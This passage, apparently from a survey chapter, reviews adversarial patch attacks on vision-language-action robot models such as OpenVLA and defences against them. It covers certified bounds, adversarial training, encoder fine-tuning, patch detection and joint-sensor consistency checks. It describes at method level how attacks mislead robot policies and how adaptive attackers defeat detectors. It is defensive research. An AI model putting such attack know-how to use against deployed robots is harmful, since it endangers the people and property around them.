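| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Proof, 99.9% confidence | l2, 1 | 79% | 64% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Proof, 99.9% confidence | l2, 3 | 68% | 29% |
| Adversarial training (Swin-L), Reznik and colleagues | Attacks | l-infinity, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Smoothing appears to do much better than LipNeXt at a radius of 1, partly because it builds on large pretrained models. But the smoothing figures come from only 100 images, so the true value for the 64% figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 73%. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues certify 81.7% of images at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classified 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% under attacks that changed each value by up to 8/255.

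The limits in the table aren't comparable with one another. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 gives an l2 distance of 6.1, which is outside every certificate listed. An l2 distance of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by two thirds of a grey level. A perturbation of about that distance was enough to make the iCub misclassify detergent as a cup. It measured 250 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.98 on the scale used here, so an encoder with a certificate of 1 for that image would narrowly have stopped it.

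### Why a patch falls outside

A patch of 50 × 50 pixels contains 7,500 values. If these differ from the values they replace by 0.3 on average, the l2 distance is 0.3 × √7,500 ≈ 26, almost nine times the largest radius in the table.

Larger radii wouldn't be a sensible way to cover patches. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph and a strawberry over the hermit crab in another. These changes measured 19 and 22. A classifier with a guaranteed radius of 26 would have to keep labelling the first image "goldfinch" even though the pineapple had replaced the bird. A guarantee against patches needs a different measure of size, such as the area that the attacker may alter.

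### A fixed label and a safe movement

A certificate guarantees only that the output is stable, so the output can still be wrong. If a robot confidently mistakes the detergent for a cup, a good certificate means it will make the same mistake for every input in the certified neighbourhood.

For a policy, the operator needs a guarantee that the action stays within some tolerance. OpenVLA chooses between bins, so in principle a label certificate applies to each of its seven choices. But the model may well give neighbouring bins similar scores. If it gives one bin a probability of 34% and the next bin 33%, the certified radius is close to zero, even though switching between them would barely move the arm.

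A Lipschitz bound can limit how much a perturbation changes the robot's action. If the features have Lipschitz constant $L$ and an action head multiplies them by a matrix $W$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the action by at most $\|W\|\,L\,\|\delta\|$. Smoothing can also provide a bound if the system averages the actions for the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. If the average action is 0.2 on a range from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound that Brau and colleagues give keeps the average between 0.12 and 0.28 under a perturbation of size 0.05. That could be tolerable for a wide bowl. For a perturbation of size 0.5, the guaranteed range runs from −0.54 to 0.79, so the arm might move backwards.

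Averaging can itself cause a collision. If half of the noisy copies lead the robot to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the averaged path leads straight into it.

### From one step to the whole task

Even a guarantee on every action does not ensure that the task succeeds, because small errors can add up over many steps, as in the earlier model of accumulating errors.

If the policy samples its actions from a distribution, we can limit the total damage by adding up the probability of a changed action at each step. If the attack can shift at most 0.1% of the probability between actions at each step, the robot takes the same action it would have taken without the attack at least 99.9% of the time. Over the 220 steps that LIBERO allows for a Spatial task, the chance of any difference is at most 22%, so the attack can raise the failure rate by at most 22 percentage points. For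 a task of 520 steps, the limit is 52 points. The limit is so loose because it assumes nothing about what happens after the first changed action.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues analysed this setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In their *state-adversarial* decision process, the attacker can change what the policy observes, within a fixed limit around the truth, but not the world itself. The policy chooses an action based on the false observation, and the effect of that action depends on the robot's true state. An attacker might do the most damage by causing smaller errors at first to lead the robot into a state from which it can't recover, so finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Defending is harder still, because there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

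They also bound the reward that an attacker can take away. The loss is at most a constant times the largest shift that the attack can cause in the policy's distribution of actions. The constant is

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $\gamma$, just below 1, is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the total reward can't exceed 100. The bound therefore says nothing useful unless the shift stays below about half a percent. Its practical value is that it gives training something to reduce. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the largest change in the policy's actions within the attack limit, which is much like stability training with the action in place of the features.

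A tighter guarantee requires knowing how the robot moves. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni and colleagues assume a robot with known linear dynamics and a vision system that estimates its position from camera images. The vision error is small near positions covered by the training images and grows with distance from them. Errors can therefore compound, because one error can push the robot farther from those positions and make the next error larger.

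A simplified version shows when the circle stays under control. Let $e$ be the largest vision error and $r$ the robot's greatest distance from familiar positions. Suppose that

$$e \le e_0+s\,r, \qquad r \le r_0+g\,e.$$

Here $s$ is the rate at which the vision error grows with distance, $g$ is how far the controller lets the robot stray for each unit of error, and $e_0$ and $r_0$ are the values without this feedback. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

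$$e \le \frac{e_0+s\,r_0}{1-s\,g} \quad \text{if } s\,g<1.$$

With $e_0$ = 5 millimetres, $r_0$ = 10 millimetres, $s$ = 0.2 and $g$ = 2, the error never exceeds 11.7 millimetres, however long the task lasts. If $s$ rises to 0.6, the product $sg$ is 1.2 and no bound follows. Dean and colleagues designed the controller to keep this feedback small. They tested the method on a synthetic example and in a driving simulator.

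They consider ordinary vision errors, but the same formula also covers a limited attack. If the vision system is $L$-Lipschitz and the attacker may change each image by at most $\epsilon$, the attack adds at most $L\epsilon$ to $e_0$. If $L\epsilon$ is 3 millimetres, the bound rises by 5 millimetres, to 16.7. This is perhaps the clearest argument for what Melis and colleagues asked for, because a smaller $L$ directly reduces how far the robot can stray. The bound doesn't yet apply to a VLA model, which usually has no separate position estimate whose error can be bounded and handles objects that slip, tip over and collide in ways no linear model describes.

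## Methods for training more stable robot vision, and how they fared in tests

Melis and colleagues (2017) proposed retraining the encoder but didn't try it. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues measured how robust training affects a working robot and concluded that such training wasn't ready for robot learning (*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, 2021). Newer methods reduce ordinary performance much less, but they defend against patches, whereas Lechner's group trained its camera network against faint changes to the whole image.

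### A robot that follows people

The four-wheeled robot follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network detects from camera images whether the person is signalling "start", "stop" or neither. A second network uses a laser scan of the surroundings to select one of seven movements, such as "forward" or "left backward".

The researchers trained the gesture network on images altered with the fast gradient sign method, which changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 or 2/255. For the steering network, they wanted a guarantee that the robot never drives forward when something is within 20 centimetres. They used *interval bound propagation*, which calculates the highest and lowest value of each number in the network over a whole set of scans. Training continues until no scan in the set can produce "forward". At level 1, the set contains scans with at least three neighbouring readings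 below 20 centimetres. At level 2, one short reading is enough, and level 3 allows the other readings to reach 4 metres instead of 3.

| Network and training | Accuracy on unaltered data | Result in seven robot scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures, ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, limit 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, limit 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
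| Steering, ordinary | 84.7% | 7 passed |
| Steering, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 passed |
| Steering, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 passed |
| Steering, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 passed |

The ordinary steering network passed every scenario, but an attacker could make it choose "forward" even when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The other three networks were immune to this attack but failed at everyday tasks such as driving down a narrow hallway.

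Lechner's group distinguishes three kinds of error. *Transient* errors affect isolated inputs, while the network handles very similar inputs correctly. *Conditional* errors cluster in one kind of situation, and *systematic* errors occur everywhere. The 18 misread gestures came from all seven scenarios, which the researchers take as a sign that the errors were transient. The steering errors were conditional. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those where "forward" is forbidden. The researchers also prove, under some assumptions, that the average error inside the protected set is no larger than outside it. This proof explains where errors occur, but the evidence that protection adds errors comes from the experiment.

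The gesture result is a weak test of the case for stable features, because the researchers retrained only the last few layers of a pretrained network. At the 2/255 limit, the network classified 32.5% of the altered training images correctly, about the same as guessing among three classes. It lost ordinary accuracy without becoming robust. This is roughly what the iCub argument would lead us to expect, since the untouched earlier layers pass on features that the attack has already shifted.

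### Larger networks in a driving simulator

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, asked whether better training methods had changed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They tested 456 models on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition.

In the driving task, a network estimates the curvature of the road from a camera image and steers a simulated car. The researchers compared a small convolutional network with five variants: a network 17 times larger, a vision transformer, a smoother activation function, a stronger penalty on large parameters, and a method that also disturbs the network's parameters during training. They trained each with attack limits from 0 to 8/255, ran 400 simulations for each model at each limit, and counted how often the car left the road.

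The larger network and the transformer coped best with strong adversarial training. The stronger penalty helped only at low limits, and the smoother activation function made the driving worse. At the higher limits, no model drove safely. None of the adversarially trained models could handle autumn or night scenes, which were missing from the training data. The improvements amounted to a few percentage points, about a tenth of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

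Network size may explain part of this. Lechner and colleagues cite a proof that smoothly fitting *n* training images of *d* values each takes at least *n* × *d* parameters. Their driving images have 160 × 48 × 3 = 23,040 values, so by this rule their largest network, with 7.7 million parameters, could smoothly fit only about 330 images. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixel values suggests, so the rule probably overstates how many parameters are needed. Today's VLA models have billions of parameters, so the 2022 findings don't necessarily apply to them.

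### Teaching the encoder to ignore a patch

Xu and colleagues paired their encoder attack, EDPA, with a defence that retrains only OpenVLA's encoder, leaving the language model and action head unchanged. Each round of retraining has two steps.

1. The attacker's side changes a 50 × 50 pixel patch by one small step to make it more harmful to the current encoder.
2. The defender's side pastes this patch into training images and adjusts the encoder so that its features match those of the original encoder on the clean images.

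After every 1,000 rounds, the patch starts again from random colours, so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ the one in training, $v$ a clean image and $v'$ the same image with the patch, the defender minimises

$$0.5\,\|\phi(v)-\phi_0(v)\|_2^2 + 0.5\,\|\phi(v')-\phi_0(v)\|_2^2 .$$

Suppose the original features of an image are (1, 0), and the new encoder gives (0.9, 0) without the patch and (0.2, 0.6) with it. The squared distances from the original features are 0.01 and 1, so the patched image accounts for nearly all of the loss. The clean-image term matters because the language model was trained on the original features. As long as the new encoder reproduces them on clean images, it can replace the old one without further training.

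This is stability training with an attack in place of random noise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a built-in difficulty. If the patch covers the mug, the defender still trains the encoder to produce the features of the visible mug, even though the encoder can't determine what is behind the patch.

The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | After fine-tuning |
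|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Largest deviation (Wang and colleagues) | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Wrong direction (Wang and colleagues) | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |

Random patches became almost harmless, so the encoder learned to ignore an unfamiliar rectangle. But optimised patches still made most attempts fail. The largest-deviation patch, which targets the action and was not used in training, was the most damaging. It may exploit small feature changes that the language model amplifies.

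The training patches were also weaker than the test patches. Each was optimised for one step per round and restarted every 1,000 rounds, so it had at most 1,000 steps of optimisation, while EDPA's own patches get up to 50,000.

### Protecting where the policy looks

In August 2026, Zhang, Yin and colleagues argued in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* that matching features isn't enough. To choose a movement, a VLA model weights the parts of the image by how relevant they seem. These attention weights compete, so a patch that attracts most of the attention leaves little for the mug and the gripper.

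Their attack, AGSD, adds this aim to EDPA's two goals. Their defence, SARF, trains a copy of the model (the student) on patched images to behave like the original (the teacher) on clean ones. It updates only the student's encoder and combines three losses:

- The feature loss compares the direction of the student's and teacher's features for each image square and averages over all squares.
- The attention loss compares where the two models look when they produce an action.
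- The geometry loss compares how similar pairs of squares are to each other, and counts mainly the squares that the instruction makes relevant.

For the attention loss, suppose the teacher gives 50% of its attention to the mug, 40% to the gripper and 10% to the spot where the patch will go. With the patch in view, the student gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 0.69, is about 0.28. It reaches zero when the student's attention matches the teacher's.

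The model computes attention from the features, so if the features matched perfectly, the attention would match too. A separate attention loss helps when the match is imperfect, because the feature loss is an average and can stay small even when a few image squares change a lot. For example, a 50 × 50 patch covers about 13 of OpenVLA's 256 image squares. If the features of those 13 change completely (a cosine of 0) and the rest stay the same, the feature loss is only 13/256 ≈ 0.05, even though those squares may receive most of the attention.

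Tests that removed one loss at a time support this. On the Spatial suite, the full method failed in 17.0% of attempts under AGSD. Removing the feature loss or the geometry loss raised the failure rate to about 36%, and removing the attention loss raised it to 87.5%. But with the attention loss alone, OpenVLA failed in 34.7% of attempts even without a patch.

SARF's average failure rate across the four suites was 23.5% without a patch, compared with 23.2% for the original model. It rose to 24.6% with a random patch and to between 26% and 27.4% with the three older attacks. Under AGSD it was 28.6%, even though the researchers had recomputed the patch against the defended model. With EDPA's defence, the average failure rate under AGSD was 96.6%.

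On a PiPER robot arm, a printed AGSD patch reduced the average success rate from 72% to 23%. With the patch present, the success rate was 65% using SARF and 40.7% using EDPA's defence. The physical trials used only this patch, so they don't show how well SARF would work against one designed to beat it.

These are remarkably good results for a defence that only fine-tunes an encoder. An attack with full access to the model raised its failure rate by only five points, which could mean that the defence is very strong or that the attack's optimisation got stuck. The researchers recomputed only AGSD against the defended model, and SARF's attention loss counters that attack's main aim. They don't report recomputing the largest-deviation attack, the older attack that did the most harm to EDPA's defence.

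In the comparison with EDPA's defence, all 20 average failure rates for the conditions that both papers cover are identical to those reported by Xu and colleagues, although most of the standard deviations differ. New runs would be unlikely to reproduce 20 averages exactly, so the authors probably copied them. It isn't clear where the different standard deviations come from.

### How VLAGuard overlaps with SARF

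*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), also published in August, reports that OpenVLA's failure rate under attack fell from 100% to 25.9% in simulation, and that real-world success rose from 23.0% to 67.4% in 2,000 trials. Yin and Zhang also worked on SARF, and the two papers describe largely the same work.

VLAGuard's defence, APFT, combines SARF's three losses with a fourth that compares how the student's and teacher's attention changes from frame to frame. Without the fourth loss, APFT's failure rates average 23.5% with no patch, 24.6% with a random patch and 28.6% under attack, the same as SARF's. Adding it lowers the failure rate under attack by 2.7 percentage points.

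VLAGuard's attack, VASA, is AGSD with a term that makes the pattern smoother. Its failure rates match AGSD's to the decimal for all three models and all four suites. Two separately optimised patches would almost certainly produce different rates somewhere, so both sets of results probably come from the same experiment.

Some of the tables contain apparent mistakes. VLAGuard's results with individual losses removed are averages over four suites, but eight of them match the SARF paper's results for Spatial alone. In the Object column of VLAGuard's main comparison, several numbers seem to have shifted by one row. For Long, two of the failure rates listed for EDPA's defence (51.5% and 54.0%) are those the SARF paper lists for SARF. These errors mostly affect the comparison with EDPA's defence, but they are a reason to wait for an independent test.

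The 2,000 real trials cover five tasks under four conditions, with 100 trials each, so APFT itself had 500.

| Condition on the PiPER arm | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original model, no patch | 71.6% |
| Original model, patch | 23.0% |
| EDPA's defence, patch | 40.6% |
| APFT, patch | 67.4% |

The first three cube-stacking results (66%, 14% and 29%) are identical to those in the SARF paper, so some of the trials may be the same. Neither paper tested the defended robot without a patch, so how much the defense reduces ordinary performance is known only from simulation. Neither reports success rates for a random printed patch on the arm, although the SARF paper shows pictures from a trial with one. Some of the drop to 23% could therefore come from placing any unfamiliar sheet in view.

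### Carrying a defence over to another task

All of these methods repeat the fine-tuning for each new version of a model. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (November 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked whether a defence learned on some tasks could protect a model trained for others. Several of these researchers had also worked on SARF.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i^R$ on source task $i$. The difference, $\Delta_i = \theta_i^R - \theta_i$, is a long list of numbers that someone can add to another encoder, provided both started from the same parameters. With several sources, the obvious choice is the average $\bar\Delta$. But updates that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the average shorter than its parts. The method, SN-TRV, keeps the direction of the average and restores its length:

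$$\theta_T^{\text{new}} = \theta_T + \frac{r}{\|\bar\Delta\|_2}\,\bar\Delta ,$$

where $\theta_T$ is the encoder for the new task and $r$ is the average length of the source updates. For example, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an average of (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71. SN-TRV stretches it to (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1. The real updates from Spatial and Object were also nearly at right angles. Their average had a length of 7.84, compared with 10.6 for the updates themselves, so SN-TRV multiplied it by about 1.35.

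The next table shows success rates for OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal and Long suites, with a patch in each of its two camera images. "Old" patches were computed against the undefended model, and "new" patches against the defended one.

| Encoder | Goal: none | Goal: old | Goal: new | Long: none | Long: old | Long: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
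| Spatial update only | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| SN-TRV | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| EDPA's defence, trained on the suite itself | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

A single borrowed update gives most of the protection, and SN-TRV comes close to training on the target suite itself. To check that length was the reason, the researchers varied the update's length but kept its direction. Slightly shorter or longer updates did nearly as well. Adding the two source updates in full, which gives twice their average, cut success under the old patches to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and hurt performance without a patch. Other ways of combining the updates did worse, even at the same length.

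The controls don't include a random encoder change of the same length. This matters for the old patches, because almost any change to the encoder might spoil a pattern made for the original. The new patches don't have this problem, and SN-TRV still helps against them. But the old patches can make a defence look much more effective than it is. On Long, recomputing the patches reduced task success with EDPA's own defence from 85.2% to 43.8%.

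The physical test used π0 on a PiPER arm, with four tasks and 100 trials per task in each condition. A printed EDPA patch reduced the average success rate from 68% to 20.3%, and SN-TRV raised it to 45.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Training on the target task itself gave 48.5%, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. A single borrowed update reached only 27.5%, a much smaller benefit than in simulation. As with SARF, the reported success rates for the arm don't include tests with a random patch or tests of the defended robot without a patch.

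SN-TRV requires access to the target model's parameters and can't transfer a defence between models with different designs. It also has the same weaknesses as the defence it is built from. The version built from EDPA's defence gave OpenVLA a success rate of 59.2% on Goal under EDPA but only 2.0% under AGSD. The version built from SARF reached 72.4% under EDPA and 71.8% under AGSD.

### What robustness costs now

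The table compares the defences, with all attack results given as failure rates. Without a patch, the original OpenVLA fails in about 23% of attempts, and the original OpenVLA-OFT fails in 3% on Goal and 7% on Long.

| Defence | Ordinary success lost | Other kinds of attack | Same attack, recomputed | Training for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA's defence | 1.5 points | 61–97% (OpenVLA) | 15% and 56% (OpenVLA-OFT, Goal and Long) | 50,000 steps |
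| SARF | 0.3 points | 26–27% (OpenVLA) | 29% (OpenVLA) | Fine-tuning, with attention from the full model |
| APFT | 0.1 points | 25–26% (OpenVLA) | 26% (OpenVLA) | As SARF, on four-frame sequences |
| SN-TRV, from EDPA's defence | 0–5.2 points | 98–99% (OpenVLA, AGSD) | 19% and 53% (OpenVLA-OFT, Goal and Long) | None, once two source defences exist |

SARF probably takes more computation per training step than EDPA's defence, because its attention loss passes gradients through the language model. None of the methods slows the robot down after training.

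These performance losses are much smaller than those Lechner's groups found, although some don't show up in the averages. EDPA's defence raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5.3 points on Object and lowered it by 4.1 on Goal. SN-TRV's largest loss was 5.2 points, for π0 on Long.

Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a defence lowers the success rate by $c$ points without an attack and raises it by $b$ points under one, the robot completes more tasks overall when the share of attempts under attack is above $c/(b+c)$. That threshold is about 4% for EDPA's defence, which loses 1.5 points and gains 34.2, and about 12% for SN-TRV on π0's Long suite. Few robots will face attacks that often, but failures caused by an attacker may do more damage than ordinary ones, which would make a defence worthwhile at a lower share.

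The 2021 verdict is therefore out of date for patches on large pretrained models, at least in simulation. The newer defences copy the original encoder's behaviour on clean images, which probably explains much of the improvement. The verdict still stands for faint changes to the whole image, because none of the newer studies tests them. Those studies also measure ordinary performance in the same simulator that supplied the training images. Adversarially trained driving networks failed in scenes outside their training data, and Yin and Zhang warn that tying features to the original encoder could make a model worse at handling new environments.

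Long tasks remain the hardest. Under the recomputed AGSD patch, OpenVLA with SARF failed in 56.8% of Long attempts, ten percentage points more than it did without a patch. In VLAGuard's physical trials, the defended robot still failed when its own arm completely hid the object, a problem that no change to the encoder can fix.

### Stable features or familiar patches?

A defended encoder might resist a patch because its features have become stable or because it has learned to recognize that kind of patch. Testing the encoder on a new kind of patch could help distinguish between these explanations.

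The evidence suggests that EDPA's defence relies mostly on familiarity with the patches used in training. Its protection carries over to new tasks, so it can't depend on particular scenes. But new patches from the same attack overcame much of that protection on Long, and AGSD, which adds only one objective to EDPA's two, left the defended model with success rates of 1% to 3% on Goal and Long.

The appearance of the patches suggests that the encoder may have learned to discount a second robot arm in the picture without becoming any more stable in other directions. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examined OpenVLA's features under the largest-deviation attack and found strong robot-like features at the patch's location. Xu and colleagues also saw arm-like patterns in their patches.

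SARF seems more likely to have produced real stability, since it held up against three attacks with other aims. But those results don't show what would happen if an attacker with one of those aims recomputed the patch against SARF. Repeating the iCub measurement would also help show whether the features have become stable. If they have, an attack with full access to the defended encoder that aims only to move the features should move them much less than before. If the encoder has only learned to resist certain patches, the attack should find new patterns that move the features as far as the old ones did.

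## Defences that leave the representation unchanged

If Melis and colleagues are right, a robot whose encoder gives a bottle of detergent the features of a cup can't recover the difference later in the network. But there are ways to protect a robot without retraining its encoder. Software can clean the image first, other sensors can contradict the camera, and a separate controller can limit the arm's movements whatever the network outputs. (The iCub's reject option also left the encoder alone, and larger perturbations got past it.)

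### Finding a patch and painting over it

To detect patches, Jedi searches for regions with unusually random pixels, LGS for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and ARMOR for regions that receive abnormal attention inside the network. Deep kNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. Feature Squeezing alters the image slightly and checks whether the model's output changes.

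*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* compares these five on OpenVLA. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random attacked frame as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Largest-deviation patch | Picture of a second robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | 0.952 | 0.781 |
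| Feature Squeezing | 0.921 | 0.533 |
| ARMOR | 0.829 | 0.509 |
| Jedi | 0.951 | 0.501 |
| LGS | 0.752 | 0.502 |

The second arm looks natural, so there is no odd texture to detect. It still cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%, depending on the suite.

Once software has found a patch, it can cover the area with grey, blur it, or fill it in using the surrounding colours (*inpainting*). None of these recovers what the patch was hiding. If the attacker has applied an adversarial pattern to the object the robot must pick up, as in *Tex3D*, covering the pattern also hides the object.

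Repairing the effects of a patch may be harder than detecting it. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) edited the model's internal features, leaving the image and the model's parameters unchanged. They found one feature that rises when a patch is in view and reduced it whenever a simple detector flagged a patch. With a patch that appeared ten times per attempt, π0.5's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without a patch. Telling the system exactly when the patch was present gave a success rate of 29.2%, so missed detections weren't what limited the improvement.

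### RECLAIM, step by step

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenVLA's attention to find a patch and to choose a repair. The method needs no extra training or second network, and it makes a full check every 20 control steps.

1. **Find suspect regions.** The software tracks how much attention the image encoder gives each part of the picture and divides the average by its fluctuation. A spot that holds 4% of the attention with a fluctuation of 0.5 points scores 8, while one that fluctuates by 2 points scores 2. The arm and gripper also attract steady attention, so the software works out from the joint angles where they should appear and lowers the scores there. It keeps at most five regions.
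2. **Try repairs.** The software applies nine edits to each region, including grey filling, blurring and inpainting, and runs the model on every result. An edit qualifies only if it draws attention away from the region and a different kind of edit leaves the attention elsewhere looking similar.
3. **Keep the best one.** The chosen repair stays in place until the next full check, unless the arm moves into the region or the model stops producing valid actions. The software also remembers up to three recent regions and tests them again. If no edit qualifies, the image goes through unchanged.

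The score for choosing between qualifying edits is

$$J = r + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|},$$

where $r$ is the share of the region's attention that the edit removes, $\Delta H$ is the drop in the model's uncertainty about its next action, and $s$ is a scale measured on normal images. If an edit cuts a region's attention from 30% to 6%, $r$ is 0.8. A drop in uncertainty equal to $s$ adds 0.15.

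The next table gives average success rates on LIBERO. There were 240 attempts per patch on OpenVLA and 80 without a patch. NORA is a smaller VLA model.

| Condition | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| OpenVLA, plain grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenVLA, patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| OpenVLA, largest deviation | 0% | 52.9% |
| OpenVLA, wrong direction | 8.8% | 38.3% |
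| OpenVLA, EDPA | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| OpenVLA, UPA-RFAS | 0% | 54.6% |
| NORA, largest deviation | 37.1% | 40.1% |

The method restores most of the performance OpenVLA loses to the attacks. NORA succeeds in 61.3% of attempts without a patch. The patch lowers this by 24 percentage points, and the method recovers about 3 of them, which is weak support for the claim that it protects different models.

It also lowers the success rate when there is no attack to repair. The loss is concentrated in the Long suite, where success fell from 50% to 30% without a patch and by 25 points with either harmless square. The 20-point drop is only four attempts out of 20, but the drops with the two harmless squares make chance an unlikely explanation.

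Consistency over time matters more than the type of repair. Restricting the repairs to inpainting lowered success under the largest-deviation patch from 52.9% to 47.9%, or 12 fewer successful attempts. Choosing the repair afresh at every step, with no memory, lowered it to 4.2%.

The defence raises the reported average delay from 265 to 549 milliseconds per step. An ordinary step still takes 263 milliseconds, but a full check takes 5.9 seconds, so the robot would act for about five seconds and then wait for almost six. The simulator pauses during the check, but a real mug can roll off the table in that time. PAD, an older method that finds patches with a separate segmentation network, reached 40.8% success and took 2.4 seconds at every step.

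Zhu and colleagues report no trial on a physical robot and no attack designed to beat RECLAIM. They optimised the patches beforehand, without the defence in place, and put them in the background. An attacker who knew the method might put a patch beside the gripper, where the software discounts attention, or optimise it to misdirect the arm without attracting much attention.

### Checking the camera against the joints

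A patch can change where the model sees the arm, but it can't change the readings of the joint sensors. *Visual-proprioceptive consistency* (VPC), the method proposed in the detector comparison above, uses this difference. The software computes from the joint angles, the arm's dimensions and the camera's calibration which image squares should show the wrist and gripper. It then compares each square's features with typical robot features and typical background features, which gives a weight $\pi_k$ for how much square $k$ resembles the robot. The weights add up to 1. If $d_k$ is the distance from square $k$ to the nearest square where the robot should be, the inconsistency is

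$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}.$$

If all the weight lies at the robot's position, as calculated from its joints, $D$ is zero. If a patch five squares away receives 20% of the weight, $D$ is √(0.2 × 25) ≈ 2.2. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the encoder's attention to the squares that contribute most, one after another, until $D$ falls far enough.

VPC scored 0.974 on the picture of a second arm, where most vision-only detectors performed at about chance. The defence raised OpenVLA's average success rate under the largest-deviation patch from 0% to 64%, close to its 68% without an attack. In a physical test, a robot arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a printed wrong-direction patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

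About 1.7% of clean OpenVLA frames set off a false alarm, or about four in a 220-step attempt. These did little damage because each hides only part of the image. A knocked camera can also trigger the alarm because its calibration is then wrong. But the method misses an attack that changes only how the model sees the mug, as *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* acknowledges.

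### When a second sensor helps

Comparing two sensors reveals an attack if both measure the same thing and the attacker has shifted only one of the measurements. Suppose a patch makes a mug appear 30 millimetres to the left, while a depth sensor still locates it correctly. An alarm set to go off at a 10-millimetre difference would detect the attack. An attacker who knew the threshold could keep the shift to 9 millimetres, so the check limits the error but doesn't remove it.

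A second camera reveals tampering with only one image stream. It helps much less against an adversarial object in the scene, because both cameras capture the object and usually pass their images to the same encoder. Liu and colleagues' attack with a simulated sheet succeeded even though the sheet was visible to both the room camera and the wrist camera.

A depth sensor can expose a photograph of a mug because the photograph is flat, but it would not expose the textured bottle that drew Lee and colleagues' robot away from the soup can. The bottle is solid and is where the camera shows it, so the sensor readings agree even though the robot reaches for the wrong object. Depth sensing also would not expose a printed sign that misleads a planner, since every measurement is correct.

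Touch sensors detect an object only after contact, but they could reveal some failures early. In the DRIFT attack, the gripper closed after about four steps, far from the object. A sensor in the fingers would show that they held nothing, and a simple rule could reopen them. But if the patch were still in view, the policy might well close them again immediately.

These checks have to be separate from the policy. π0 already receives the state of its joints and gripper along with the images, and patches still made it fail.

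### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for image classifiers. They considered attackers who don't know that a detector exists, attackers who know what kind it is, and attackers who have full access to it. One detector, trained to put adversarial digits in a class of their own, caught 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker optimised against both the classifier and the detector, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger.

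All ten detectors failed against an attacker who targeted them, although with a few the attacker had to alter the image somewhat more, mainly when the image was simple. Carlini and Wagner also warn that a detector often looks much stronger than it is when it is included in the attacker's objective in the most obvious way.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye and two colleagues, similarly showed that many defences that appeared to stop gradient-based attacks had only made the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step whose output doesn't change smoothly. An attacker can replace such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The three researchers got around seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. RECLAIM contains several non-smooth steps, such as thresholds and the choice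 of a single best edit, so an ordinary gradient attack on it might fail even if the defence is weak.

How many of the robot defences have faced an informed attacker? RECLAIM and *Detect and Suppress* have not. VPC has faced two adaptive attacks in simulation, both on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. In one, the attacker tried to keep the robot's features intact. In the other, the attacker added $D$ itself to the objective:

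$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda D.$$

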